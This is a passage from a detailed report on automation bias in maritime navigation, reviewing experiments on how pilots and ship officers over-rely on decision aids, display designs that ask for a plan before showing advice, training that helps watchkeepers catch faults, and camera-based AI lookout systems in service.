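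| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Time saved after the engine failure, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

The increase from one pilot to six is the clearest result. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in the same direction, about one time in 50. This is fairly strong evidence that recommendations made pilots overlook the traffic, though somewhat weaker after accounting for the three comparisons with the no-AI group.

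The evidence that continuous support protects pilots from a bad recommendation is much weaker. Three of the eight pilots who had both continuous support and recommendations were over-reliant, compared with six of the eight who had recommendations alone. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. A study would need roughly 30 pilots in each group to detect a difference of this size reliably.

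Eight pilots were shown recommendations alone. Five of them considered the recommended airports, and all five chose Hanover without thinking about traffic. The other three ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options, and two of those three thought about traffic. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that independent reasoning matters. But the pilots chose for themselves whether to ignore the AI, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

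The heart-attack case shows why a trial needs a group without the tool. The AI favoured Casablanca, which four pilots consulted beforehand had said they would avoid. All 24 pilots with an AI version chose it, but so did seven of the eight without AI, so the result is weak evidence that pilots were obeying the AI. Casablanca was about ten minutes closer, which mattered because the passenger was dying.

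Recommendations didn't make pilots faster than continuous support did. In the heart-attack case, pilots who had both recommendations and continuous support decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. Many of the pilots with both had already settled on Casablanca in case of an urgent problem, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. Pilots without a plan had to check the recommendation first. Zhang and colleagues began timing when the pilot opened the display or switched it to emergency mode, so the decision times leave out this earlier preparation. It is still useful to move work from an emergency to a quiet period, and an officer of the watch has many of those.

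Interruptions reduced the benefit. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine while the aircraft kept moving, so their earlier understanding of the situation was out of date. A ship's officer's plan would become outdated in the same way if the officer stopped to answer the radio.

The highlights also influenced pilots, even though they didn't recommend anything. In the Hamburg case, the system marked slightly wet runways in red, including Berlin's. Pilots without AI dismissed the wet runways in a few words or didn't mention them, but several pilots who saw the highlights found the colour hard to ignore, even though they judged the runways safe. A status display that colours an option red can therefore act as advice.

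All the pilots accepted the highlights in principle, but they disagreed about recommendations. Seventeen found them helpful or wanted them added, and eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. Thirty of the 32 said the display's greatest value was a quick overview of information they now have to gather from several places.

### Deciding before the advice appears

Some of the pilots suggested the system show its recommendation only after they had decided. One compared this to a captain who keeps quiet about their preferred airport so that the first officer will give an independent opinion.

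Cognitive forcing designs make the user think before accepting advice. One design asks for a decision before showing the advice, and another makes the user wait for it. According to Zhang and colleagues, these designs reduce over-reliance, but people like using them less. They also give no help during the user's first decision, when help would often be most valuable. Most of the experiments behind these findings used simple tasks and non-expert participants.

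Some arithmetic shows where the benefit comes from. Suppose each encounter has one right and one wrong manoeuvre, an officer and an aid are each right in 80 of 100 encounters, and their errors are unrelated. If the officer decides before seeing the advice, both will be right 64 times, both will be wrong 4 times, and they will disagree 32 times. If the officer sees the advice first and copies it without thought half the time, they will agree on the right manoeuvre 72 times and on the wrong one 12 times, and will disagree only 16 times.

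Each disagreement gives the officer a reason to check. If checking always revealed the right answer, an officer who decides first would end up right 96 times, and one who sees the advice first 88 times. Without checking, deciding first gains nothing in this example, because the officer would be right 80 times whether they always kept their original plan or always followed the aid. A decide-first display therefore has to help officers investigate disagreements as well as reveal them. Otherwise, officers may just defend the plan they entered.

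Deciding first takes time, but in the crossing encounter the delay only slightly reduces the closest approach. Each minute of delay before a 30° turn to starboard reduces it by about 0.07 miles, or 120 metres. Two minutes of thought would reduce it from 1.7 miles to just under 1.6.

The procedure is also practical for navigators. Participants in the AIM trial wrote down their plans before each run. If a display had interrupted them only when their plan clearly differed from AIM's suggestion, it would have done so about one time in four. But officers would then learn to treat no interruption as approval, and they would get no warning about a wrong plan if the aid suggested it too.

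### When people see the reading and carry on

A changing confidence reading works only if people act on it. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), participants inspected roads for potholes with a drone, choosing between automatic inspection and checking by eye. When the simulated weather turned bad, poor visibility and sound effects made the change hard to miss, and an indicator showed that the automatic inspection had become much less reliable. Participants who had only the indicator still didn't switch to manual inspection significantly more often, even though they would have done better by eye.

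Other participants also received a prompt when their choice suggested that they trusted the system too much or too little. In bad weather, they were better at telling potholes from undamaged road, and the improvement was statistically significant with a verbal prompt. Their overall accuracy was also higher, but not significantly so. The prompt may work partly because it is rare, unlike the word "Verify", which Skitka's students saw with every directive and ignored.

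The system has to compare its chance of being right with the user's to determine when to prompt. Okamura and Yamada could assume these values for their task, but estimates for a watch officer would be much less dependable. A bridge system could use a cruder trigger, such as a sharp fall in its confidence while the officer has neither touched the radar nor entered a plan.

Reliability information can also increase use of a tool. *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference*, a 2022 paper on decision support in business, cites a study of mobile devices in which people relied more on a system when they saw how reliable it was. The extra reliance could improve decisions or cause new commission errors, depending on whether the output was correct.

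The mix of cases people see may matter more than how a display presents confidence. *In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which participants saw 25 images with a classifier's labels. The researchers varied both how the classifier's confidence was presented and the mix of confident and unsure labels. People who saw only high-confidence labels corrected significantly fewer of them and trusted the system more afterwards. Officers would probably challenge a ship's system less if designers hid its low-confidence advice to reduce clutter.

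### A display for the crossing encounter

These findings suggest a display that first describes the situation, then prompts the officer for a plan, and only then gives advice. The times in the table are those remaining before the closest approach in the 18-minute encounter.

| Time | What appears | Evidence | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any risk arises | Nearby traffic, shallow water and room to turn, with no advice | Continuous support helped pilots prepare | Officers will use it on a quiet watch |
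| 18 minutes | "Crossing from starboard, 0.5 miles", and whether radar and AIS agree | Wrong status information did less harm than wrong commands | Comparing the sources will expose bad data |
| 18 to 16 minutes | A request for the officer's plan | Deciding first reduced over-reliance in other tasks | Officers will enter a real plan |
| After the plan, or at 12 minutes | The advice beside the plan, with the main argument against each | None for this layout | All of it |
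| With the advice | A line showing recent changes in confidence, and the reason for any fall | A changing reading helped pilots in icing | The benefit carries over to traffic |
| After the turn | The bearing expected if the turn is working, and the actual bearing | Pilots with the changing reading reversed more failed responses | A bearing can replace physical feedback |
| Too late to plan | A single command | Bragg and colleagues' recommendation for urgent problems | When to switch |

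The 12-minute limit is for an officer who is busy or hasn't noticed the other ship. At that point, a 30° turn to starboard would still leave about 1.3 miles between the ships. Without the limit, a display that withholds advice until the officer gives a plan could show none when the officer needs it most.

Suppose the aid wrongly recommends a 30° turn to port, perhaps because it gives saving time more weight than the rule against crossing ahead. An officer who has already entered a turn to starboard sees the disagreement at once, and the argument against the port turn, "crosses ahead of the other ship", appears beside it. If the officer accepts the advice anyway, the display shows after six minutes, while there is still time to turn back, that the bearing is 050° instead of the 038° that a successful turn to starboard would have produced.

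The display would help much less if the officer and the aid both relied on the same false position for the other ship, because their plans would probably match. Radar and AIS therefore have to be compared before the officer makes a plan, and the display shouldn't hide a difference between the two positions by merging them into one symbol.

The last row is the least certain. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* (2026) proposes that support should increase in steps the pilot can reverse, except when danger is so close that someone has to act immediately. It presents this as a proposition for experiments to test. On a ship, when to switch to a command would depend on how quickly the vessel turns, and a command that arrives too early would bring back the problem the rest of the display is meant to avoid.

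Officers may also find the request for a plan tiresome. In a busy strait it could appear many times an hour, and they might enter any turn just to see the advice, much as ECDIS users silence alarms without reading them. The system could limit the request to encounters in which the officer's own ship has to give way, or in which the system's confidence is falling. A simulator trial could test this by recording how often officers' plans match what they then do, and whether they match less often towards the end of a watch.

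## Training watchkeepers to notice faults and reject wrong advice

Training can change how officers use a tool. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training does not prevent automation bias, but it may make errors less common. Researchers have tested whether a short lesson helps mariners notice a fault, but the evidence on rejecting wrong advice comes mostly from engineering students who practised with an aid that sometimes failed.

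### A compass that drifts

A ship's gyrocompass supplies the heading that the autopilot steers by. If the compass slowly drifts, the autopilot turns the ship to keep the displayed heading constant, so the display looks normal while the ship leaves its course. In *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era*, Chan, Golightly and colleagues (2025) used this fault to test 60 men, of whom 30 were qualified officers and 30 were cadets with at least 12 months at sea.

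Just before the exercise, each man watched one of two five-minute videos. The behavioural video explained situation awareness, automation bias and complacency, and gave advice on managing each. The technical video covered the autopilot, ECDIS and radar, and how they might be adapted for autonomous ships. Fifteen officers and 15 cadets saw each video.

Each participant then kept a 30-minute watch in a simulator, with the ship heading due west on autopilot and one other ship nearby. He had routine paperwork to complete, and alarms sounded every five minutes to imitate a real bridge. After 12.5 minutes the main gyrocompass began to drift, and the ship turned to port by 1° a minute. By the end it was heading about 253°, though the main gyrocompass still showed 270°. A second gyrocompass gave the correct heading, and the wake and the rudder indicator also offered clues.

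The ship left its track slowly at first. If it travels v metres a minute, its distance from the track after t minutes is

v × (180/π) × (1 − cos t°).

At 14 knots, the speed in an earlier experiment by the same group, v is 432 metres a minute. The ship would be only 94 metres off its track after five minutes and about 590 metres off after 12.5 minutes, when an alarm warned that it had strayed too far. Five minutes later, at the end of the exercise, it would be about 1.1 kilometres off.

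Only 18 of the 60 men noticed the fault. Of these, 15 were among the 30 who had seen the behavioural video, and three were among the 30 who had seen the technical one. The table below gives the split by rank, calculated from the published percentages. These percentages give whole numbers of people only if the paper swapped two groups' figures for noticing the fault before the alarm, so the table assumes that it did.

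| Group (15 men in each) | Noticed before the alarm | Noticed after it | Never noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers, behavioural video | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Cadets, behavioural video | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Officers, technical video | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Cadets, technical video | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Chance alone would produce a gap this wide between the two videos less than one time in 600. Rank probably mattered too, since 13 of the 30 officers noticed the fault but only 5 of the 30 cadets did. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in 20.

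Chan and colleagues conclude that training mattered more than rank, partly because cadets who saw the behavioural video and officers who saw the technical one did not differ significantly. But the cadets had the better video and the officers had more experience, so the similar results suggest only that these advantages roughly offset each other. The totals are better evidence for the conclusion, because they differed by 12 people between the videos and by eight between the ranks.

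The alarm helped surprisingly little. Of the 51 men who had not noticed the fault before the alarm sounded, only nine noticed it afterwards. They had been hearing irrelevant alarms throughout the watch and had probably learned to ignore them, as ECDIS users do when false alarms are frequent.

### No untrained group

The trial had no untrained group, so it shows that one video worked better than the other but not that either worked better than no training. The technical video may even have done harm by presenting the autopilot as a basis for future autonomous ships, which could have made the equipment seem more dependable. Chan and colleagues suggest that future research compare trained and untrained participants.

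The nearest available baseline is the group's earlier experiment, published in 2022, in which 28 officers and cadets faced a similar compass fault without seeing a video. Twelve (43 per cent) noticed the fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who saw the behavioural video in 2025. Seven (25 per cent) noticed it before the alarm, compared with 27 per cent of those who saw the video.

These figures may understate the benefit of the behavioural video, which appears to be almost zero, because the earlier fault was probably easier to notice. The ship turned through 20° in just under seven minutes, about three times as fast as in 2025. But participants had only 11 minutes to notice the earlier fault, compared with 17.5 in the later trial. The two experiments differ too much to separate the benefit of the behavioural video from the harm done by the technical one.

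The behavioural video may also have worked as a hint, because participants who have just watched a lesson on automation bias can guess that some automation is about to fail. The 2022 experiment suggests that alertness may matter too. Every participant did two exercises, one with the compass fault and one with repeated fire alarms. Nine of the 12 who noticed the fault had done the fire-alarm exercise first. That exercise taught them nothing about compasses, but it may have left them more alert.

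Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had the lesson fresh in mind, and propose testing people an hour, a day or a week later. On a ship, the effect would have to last for months. *Transition towards autonomous shipping*, Chan's 2024 doctoral thesis, also recommends behavioural training for officers. But its final simulator study, with 60 participants, appears to be the same trial, so it does not independently confirm the result.

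Existing courses had no clear effect in the 2022 experiment. Five of the 12 who noticed the fault had taken extra training on automated systems, as had nine of the 16 who missed it. The person who noticed it fastest had finished an advanced course on navigation equipment a week earlier, but one person's result is weak evidence that the course helped. The paperwork's effect is also uncertain. In 2022, almost everyone who completed more than half of it missed the fault. In 2025, both the man who completed the most paperwork and the man who completed the least missed the fault.

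### Noticing a fault and finding its cause

Noticing a fault means realizing that something is wrong, while diagnosing it means working out what. With the drifting compass, an officer might first notice that the gyrocompass shows 270° while successive GPS positions run along 265°. At 14 knots, a 1.2-knot sideways current would produce the same gap, so the compass may be fine. Seven minutes later the gap is 12°, which would require a 3-knot current. In most open water, that should make the officer suspect the equipment.

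Checking the second gyrocompass then shows that the two disagree, but not which one is wrong. The ship's magnetic compass, corrected for its known errors, can show which it is. If a current were responsible, all three compasses would agree. The officer has to be attentive enough to start these checks and must know the equipment to complete them.

Chan and colleagues traced the process with an event tree, a diagram that starts with a fault and branches at each point where someone could respond to it. They counted how many participants took each branch.

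| Step | Behavioural video (of 30) | Technical video (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Examined the radar and bridge controls | Nearly two-thirds | One-third |
| Called the master | 15 | 3 |
| Switched the autopilot to the working gyrocompass | 5 | 3 |
| Asked the engine crew to test the steering gear | 2 | 1 |

Only the three men who reached the last step counted as having diagnosed the fault correctly. This standard is strict, because switching to the working gyrocompass fixes the fault and the steering test only rules out another cause. Even so, only eight of the 60 switched.

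Chan and colleagues say that the behavioural video improved diagnosis as well as noticing, but a difference of two men against one is no evidence of that. Among those who called the master, all three who had watched the technical video went on to switch compasses, compared with five of the 15 who had watched the behavioural video. A difference that large would occur by chance about one time in 15. A lesson on attention may make more people look, while a lesson on equipment may help those who look find the cause. Chan and colleagues suggest testing a combined course.

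Someone who notices a fault without diagnosing it may undo their own correction. In a 2022 study, participants who noticed the fault commonly took manual control, put the ship back on course and then handed control back to the autopilot. The ship would then begin to turn again unless they had also changed compasses.

Calling the master is sensible in open water, where there is time to investigate, but less useful close to land. The mate of the *Lauren Hansen* noticed an unexpected turn and went to fetch the master, leaving the faulty autopilot engaged. Training for such cases could teach an immediate response that doesn't require diagnosing the fault, such as steering by hand and checking the heading against the magnetic compass.

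Twenty-one men recorded the fault in the logbook, although the researchers counted 18 as having noticed it. An entry could still help, because the next officer might read it and investigate.

The questionnaires did not identify who would notice a fault. In 2025, after the watch, participants answered questions about their own ship, nearby traffic and the alarms. Those who had missed the fault scored slightly higher than those who had noticed it, although the difference was not significant. Those who had noticed the fault said they trusted automated systems less, but they answered after seeing one fail, so the failure may have caused the distrust. The two videos also made no apparent difference to workload.

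### What people lose track of while the autopilot steers

In *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?*, Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues (2023) measured awareness during a voyage instead of afterwards. Sixteen students in Berlin, none of them mariners, took a simulated 75-metre coaster through a Danish fjord. Each student steered one route by hand and used an autopilot on the other. Half had only simple extra tasks, while the other half had more, including remembering a four-digit number for a minute.

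The experimenters froze the simulation three times on each route, hid the screen and asked the students questions covering three levels of situation awareness: perceiving what is there, understanding it and predicting what comes next. They asked how many ships were close by, how much water was under the keel and how the ship would change course at the next waypoint.

Both the autopilot and the extra work reduced students' awareness, and scores were lowest when students had both, even though the autopilot freed them from steering. The largest losses were in prediction. Students using the autopilot were also worse at reporting how many ships were close, although the display marked those ships in bright red.

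But with the autopilot on, the students were better at recalling buildings and other structures on the shore. They were evidently still looking around, but paying less attention to what mattered for navigation. Telling them to look out of the window more might therefore not address the problem.

Part of the loss may have been harmless, because someone using a working autopilot doesn't need to know the next turn, as they would when steering by hand. The autopilot never failed in this experiment, so the results cannot show whether the students with lower scores would have been slower to catch a fault.

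The experiment was a pilot study with only eight people at each level of workload, and it didn't test any training. Müller-Plath and colleagues ask how training or tools might counteract the loss. One possibility is to have officers predict where the ship will be in ten minutes and then check. During the compass fault, this would have given an officer a specific position to compare with the real one. The exercise resembles entering a plan before seeing advice, but nobody has tested whether it helps officers catch equipment faults.

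### Practising with an aid that fails

Instructors can also let trainees experience a failure instead of describing one to them. The main evidence comes from Berlin experiments on a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which a computer normally keeps running. When a fault develops, an automated aid raises an alarm and gives a diagnosis, and the operator decides whether to accept the diagnosis. Operators can check the aid against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading stays hidden until they click on it, so the click log shows which readings each operator checked.

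In an experiment published in 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey gave this task to 24 people. All knew that the aid could fail, but only some saw it give wrong diagnoses during practice. In the test that followed, these trainees checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard about failures, but still not always thoroughly enough. People who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least.

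Even so, many participants in these experiments followed wrong advice. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports that between 20 and 75 per cent did so across this experiment and two others using the same kind of task.

The trainees who had met wrong diagnoses did not check more when the aid was silent. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) used another group to test whether trainees who had met missed alarms would check diagnoses more. They analysed results from 23 engineering students, all of whom had been told that the aid could fail. During practice, the aid failed to report two of ten faults for about half the students and worked perfectly for the rest. In the test, it missed the tenth and thirteenth of 14 faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

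| Measure | Met missed alarms in practice | Only told about failures |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid was silent | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Failed to notice the first fault the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Failed to notice the second | 18% | 22% |

The second group caught up after the first missed alarm in the test. An officer will probably learn the same lesson from the first serious failure at sea, so the advantage of training is that officers can learn it in a simulator first.

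The lesson did not carry over to wrong advice. Before the aid's first failure in the test, both groups checked about 60 per cent of the readings they needed to verify its diagnoses. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74 per cent of all students followed it, with no clear difference between the groups. That last comparison is limited because everyone had experienced two missed alarms by then. But most students accepted the wrong diagnosis even after seeing the aid miss faults, which supports the same conclusion.

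A simulator exercise in which the collision alarm fails may not prepare officers for a bad manoeuvre recommendation. Bahner and colleagues recommend that trainees experience failures of each function the automation performs. On a bridge, those would include a missed ship, a wrong position and a wrong turn.

### How long the lesson lasts, and looking without seeing

Reichenbach and colleagues tested how practice with a wrong diagnosis affects people's response to a later one. They gave 88 engineering students the life-support task after making sure that each could diagnose faults without the aid. For half of them, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before another wrong one.

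Two of the 44 students with early experience of a wrong diagnosis followed the later one, compared with nine of the 44 without it. Chance would produce a gap this wide about one time in 20. The results suggest that experience of a wrong diagnosis helps people reject the next one, although only 11 students in the trial made the error.

The longer run of correct diagnoses did not make errors more common. This is encouraging, but a run of 20 over two hours is a poor test of how watchkeepers would respond after months of uneventful watches.

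Trust fell sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly as the aid kept working, but checking stayed high throughout. Students who had seen the failure checked 97 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 per cent among those who had seen no failure. An instructor who relied on a trust questionnaire might wrongly conclude that the lesson had worn off.

Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not checked all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen, including three who said that a nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Only one of the 11 knew what the contrary readings showed and followed the aid anyway.

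Skitka had distinguished between failing to look at contrary evidence and seeing it but giving the machine more weight. These four students instead looked at the evidence without taking it in. This suggests a limit to the training, since repeated practice can turn a check into a routine that trainees perform correctly but learn nothing from. Asking trainees to state the reading, and what it should be if the aid is right, would make it easier to detect when they haven't taken the reading in.

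### Speaking up on the bridge

Bridge resource management trains a team to use its people, information and equipment. It covers situation awareness, teamwork and challenge, where challenge means that anyone may question a reading or a decision and expect a reply. At Sitka, a pilot knew that the pier was longer than the chart showed but did not say so. A second person helps only if their information reaches the decision-maker. Simply adding a second person did not help in Skitka's experiments with pairs.

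Christie (2026), in *Maritime Training*, draws on three years of enhanced training with more than 300 deck officers. Christie's organization supports such training and so has an interest in the subject, but Christie acknowledges that officers who agree in a classroom that they should speak up may still hesitate when the master is busy with a pilot. The article gives no figures on whether officers catch more errors after the course.

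Simulator exercises run by Stephen Window, head of The Nautical Institute Academy, provide some evidence on communication. *Why do ships 'zig' when they should have 'zagged'?* (Window, 2023) describes an exercise in which a blindfolded master was in charge of a ship in the Dover Strait. One team member read the ECDIS, another read the radar, and both could speak only to the master. The ECDIS operator withheld information in 10 per cent of cases, compared with 40 per cent in conventional exercises where the master could see the screens.

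In the conventional exercises, people most often said they withheld information because the master already knew it. The blindfold meant they could no longer assume this, and the master had to ask. But the 10 per cent figure describes behaviour during the exercise, not after training. Afterwards, 84 per cent of participants intended to change how they passed on information, though that is much weaker evidence than their behaviour on a later watch would be.

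The exercise also did little to stop the radar operators from leaving things out. One operator thought a ship to starboard was passing clear and did not mention it, so the master had no chance to question that judgement.

In Window's other exercise, two qualified mariners shared command but could not communicate. Another ship approached on a steady bearing in 3-mile visibility, so the rules for restricted visibility applied. No participant followed them in any of the 26 runs, yet all answered questions about them correctly in a test afterwards. In 22 runs, one officer countermanded or cancelled out the other's action. Knowing a rule, or the definition of automation bias, does not ensure that an officer will recognize when it applies.

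Window recommends that officers check the ECDIS position by another method and tell the team the result. They should do the same with the CPA and TCPA from radar and AIS. The check has to use a different source, which the hourly plotting on the *Royal Majesty* did not. An officer could say, "GPS puts us two miles off the headland, and radar gives the same distance." Anyone on the bridge can then question either measurement.

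There is good reason to teach such checks, but none of these sources measured whether this helps officers catch a false position. The ECDIS study found that officers fully understood the value of such checks only after encountering bad data themselves. The Berlin results suggest that trainers could provide that experience by planting a false position in a simulator. Access may be a problem, because although officers must be trained in human factors, Window notes that bridge team courses with simulation are not mandatory for most merchant ships.

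### An instructor who contradicts the AI

*A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill* (Tsipursky, November 2026) proposes a drill in which trainees challenge AI advice. A watchkeeping assistant gives a reassuring summary of a developing situation. The instructor then supplies a conflicting observation from another source, and the trainee must explain the discrepancy before deciding which advice to trust.

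The instructor looks for four things:

- whether the trainee can state exactly what the summary claims
- which observations would confirm or contradict it
- what remains unknown
- when the problem should go to the officer or master with authority to decide.

For example, the assistant might classify a fishing boat as passing clear, while the instructor says its compass bearing has not changed for six minutes. A good trainee would point out that the assistant's summary describes the boat's predicted path, and that a steady bearing suggests a risk of collision. The trainee would then check the radar and ask when the assistant last updated its data.

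Tsipursky presents the drill as hypothetical and gives no outcome data. Its aim is sensible, but the drill gives the trainee the contrary evidence, so it would train officers to weigh evidence rather than search for it. In the Berlin experiments, most people who followed wrong advice had not checked all the evidence. A second version could train officers to search by leaving the contradiction on another instrument without mentioning it.

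Instructors would also need to include cases in which the AI tool is right, or a trainee could get full marks by rejecting all its advice. Even then, frequent errors in training may make the tool seem less reliable than it is at sea, so instructors should explain that they have added extra failures. They should also include drills in which the tool misses a ship, because practice with wrong advice may not improve trainees' checking when the tool gives no alert.

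### A planned test with officers

CORDIS, the EU's public record of the research it funds, describes a postdoctoral project in Espoo, Finland, that would test calibration training. Maritime officers and technically trained people from outside shipping would first navigate by hand in a realistic bridge simulator. They would then supervise an autonomous passage in which the system makes a deliberately flawed decision. Finally, some of them would receive the calibration training, which teaches people to match their trust to the system's reliability.

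The researchers hope to produce a procedure for when and how to intervene, modelled on the written night orders that a captain leaves for the watch. They have not yet published results. The project description does not specify whether participants will face another flawed decision after the training. If they do not, the experiment could show who rejects bad advice but not whether the training helps.

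The untrained participants would also have to receive a second flawed decision. By then, everyone would have seen the system fail once, and the Berlin experiments suggest that this experience alone makes people more careful. If only the trained group took the second test, the researchers could mistake the effect of the first failure for an effect of the course.

The researchers will also need enough participants, because each flawed decision yields only one yes-or-no answer per person. If half the untrained participants followed the flawed decision and training reduced that share to a quarter, they would need about 58 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to record how often people rejected correct decisions, and repeat the test months later to see whether the effect of the training lasts.

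## AI watchkeeping assistants in service, 2025–2026

Camera-based assistants already help keep watch on merchant ships, but researchers are still planning tests of how officers supervise such systems. Managers who have installed the assistants report safer navigation. Seafarers also see benefits but worry that younger colleagues will stop judging traffic for themselves. Both groups are reporting experience and opinion rather than counting how often officers follow wrong warnings.

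### From camera image to warning

Orca AI makes an assistant that combines daylight and thermal cameras with the ship's radar and AIS. Thermal cameras detect heat, so they can pick out a boat at night. The cameras may clearly show a small wooden boat that has no AIS transmitter and returns only a weak radar echo. Software of this kind first detects possible objects in the image and classifies them, for instance as fishing boats or buoys. It then matches them with radar echoes and AIS reports (called fusion), ranks the results by danger, and displays the most urgent.

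A camera measures direction much better than distance. If it is h metres above the sea and sees a boat's waterline at a small angle θ (in radians) below the horizontal, the distance is about

R = h / θ,

and an error of δ in the angle changes the calculated distance by about R²δ / h. Suppose the camera is 30 metres up and its image covers 60° with 3,840 pixels, so that each pixel covers about 0.016°. For a boat 3 miles away, a sideways error of one pixel misplaces it by 1.5 metres. The same error in the height of the waterline changes the distance by roughly 300 metres. Two such errors in sightings a minute apart could make the closing speed wrong by more than 10 knots. The software therefore has to average many images or take the distance from radar.

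This weakness also affects the ranking if the software sorts boats by CPA and only the camera has detected one of them. But the camera's bearings are precise enough for the steady-bearing check, which needs no distance. An assistant that displayed recent bearings would let the officer check its calculated CPA against them.

A detection program normally scores each possible object and displays only those that reach a threshold set by its designers. If the threshold is 0.5, a boat that scores 0.51 appears on the screen, but the officer sees only empty water where a boat scores 0.49. Neither The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* nor MarineLink's *Tech Talk* (2026) mentions whether Orca AI's display shows this uncertainty, though both discuss the company. At a minimum, officers need to know when fog or spray has shortened the camera's range, because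 the absence of a warning is then much weaker evidence that the water is clear.

In November 2025 Orca AI launched Co-Captain, which lets ships warn each other about boats without AIS, heavy traffic, GPS interference and severe weather. These warnings give an officer more time, but they go out of date. A fishing boat moving at 8 knots can be 4 miles from its reported position half an hour later.

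### The operators' case

In its 2025 annual report, summarized by MarineLink, the MAIB noted that people are poor at watching for rare events and that watchkeepers with too little to do find other ways to occupy themselves. In March 2025 the cargo ship *Solong* hit the anchored tanker *Stena Immaculate* off the East Yorkshire coast. *Human watchkeepers under microscope* (Bensalhia, 2025) reports the MAIB's finding that neither ship had a dedicated lookout, although visibility was patchy. Cameras do not lose concentration as people do, but patchy visibility hampers them too.

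The container-ship company Seaspan expanded its use of Orca AI from limited trials to 100 ships. Torsten Pedersen, who was involved in that rollout and now runs ship management for the fleet owned by the shipping line CMA CGM, described the results to The Maritime Executive in September 2026. His team analysed recorded manoeuvres from arrivals and departures, when mistakes have the worst consequences. They gave captains feedback and recognized those who performed exceptionally well. Some of the risky patterns came from pilots' decisions, and the recordings gave the company specific examples to discuss with the pilots.

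Most risky manoeuvres end safely, so a captain may repeat one for years without learning how little margin there was. A recording shows the margin every time, which is a strong argument for making one. If someone reviewed the recordings and marked where the assistant was wrong, they could also capture the errors that officers caught, which accident reports seldom include.

The evidence that the assistant reduced risk is much weaker. The Maritime Executive reports that Pedersen's team saw immediate safety improvements. It also cites "real-world test data" suggesting a lower risk of collision. The article gives no figures for either claim and no comparison with ships that lacked the system. A convincing study would define how close an encounter had to be to count as risky, then compare the number of such encounters per hour in traffic for ships with and without the assistant over the same months.

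Without a comparison group, random variation can be mistaken for improvement. Suppose 100 equally skilled captains each have an average of four risky encounters a quarter. The ten with the worst figures in one quarter will average nearly eight through bad luck. In the next quarter they will average about four, whether or not anyone gives them feedback. Managers who focus on these ten will see their average halve and may credit the system.

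Even if the improvement was real, it might have come from the managers' feedback rather than live warnings on the bridge. Pedersen himself says that able, motivated officers will get better with the technology, but that a company that hires people who are "happy with just being on board" will gain nothing.

Kalevi Tervo of ABB, which develops electronic lookouts, told MarineLink that they help most in good weather on the open sea, where little changes and people get tired or bored. He said the bridge could then be unattended under certain conditions. He also pointed out that a human lookout does undocumented work, such as deciding that the officer needs information nobody asked for. Seaspan's feedback, by contrast, covered harbour approaches, when several people are normally on the bridge. A lone officer on a quiet ocean watch is more likely to rely on the camera instead of keeping a lookout.

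Whether the assistant helps that officer depends on how much the officer still keeps a lookout. Suppose the officer alone misses 5 per cent of small boats, the camera misses 10 per cent, and their misses are unrelated. If the officer keeps looking, the pair will miss only 0.5 per cent. If the officer just waits for warnings, the pair will miss 10 per cent, twice as many as the officer alone. At these rates, the assistant does more harm than good if the officer relies on it alone for more than about 47 per cent of the watch. The rates are invented, but fleet recordings could supply real ones.

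Robosys, another developer, has tried to build trust by showing that its software steers as people do. In trials at the Australian Maritime College, participants tried to identify which routes humans had planned. The company told MarineLink that the software's choices fell in the middle of the range. This offers some reassurance that the software won't make odd manoeuvres, but if it plans as people do, it may also share their mistakes, giving an officer less reason to treat its agreement as a check.

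### What seafarers told the Antwerp researchers

Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, surveyed students and alumni of the Antwerp Maritime Academy between December 2025 and mid-April 2026. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, about half of them captains or officers of the watch.

Each participant played a master whose officer had called them too late about an unclear close encounter. They looked at ECDIS and AIS images and described what they would do. They then saw the same images with advice from a "maritime assistant" and the importance it gave to speed and rudder. A second scenario was more ambiguous, with four other vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy nearby. The assistant was a mock-up that always gave the right answer, which a captain on the research team had worked out.

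Participants tended to disagree that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable, with a median of 2 on a five-point scale. The median for statements expressing confidence in it was a neutral 3. Trust was about the same in both scenarios. It did not differ clearly by age or experience, but several groups had ten people or fewer, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Most participants also disagreed that they had changed their plans after seeing the assistant's advice. Their own answers were already mostly correct, so this doesn't show that they judged the advice independently. Someone whose plans are right nine times in ten would change only one plan in ten, even if they always deferred to an assistant that was always right.

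The survey therefore measures attitudes and not automation bias. It recorded people's decisions before they saw any advice, so if the assistant had been wrong in some of the images, the researchers could have measured automation bias by counting how many people abandoned a correct plan.

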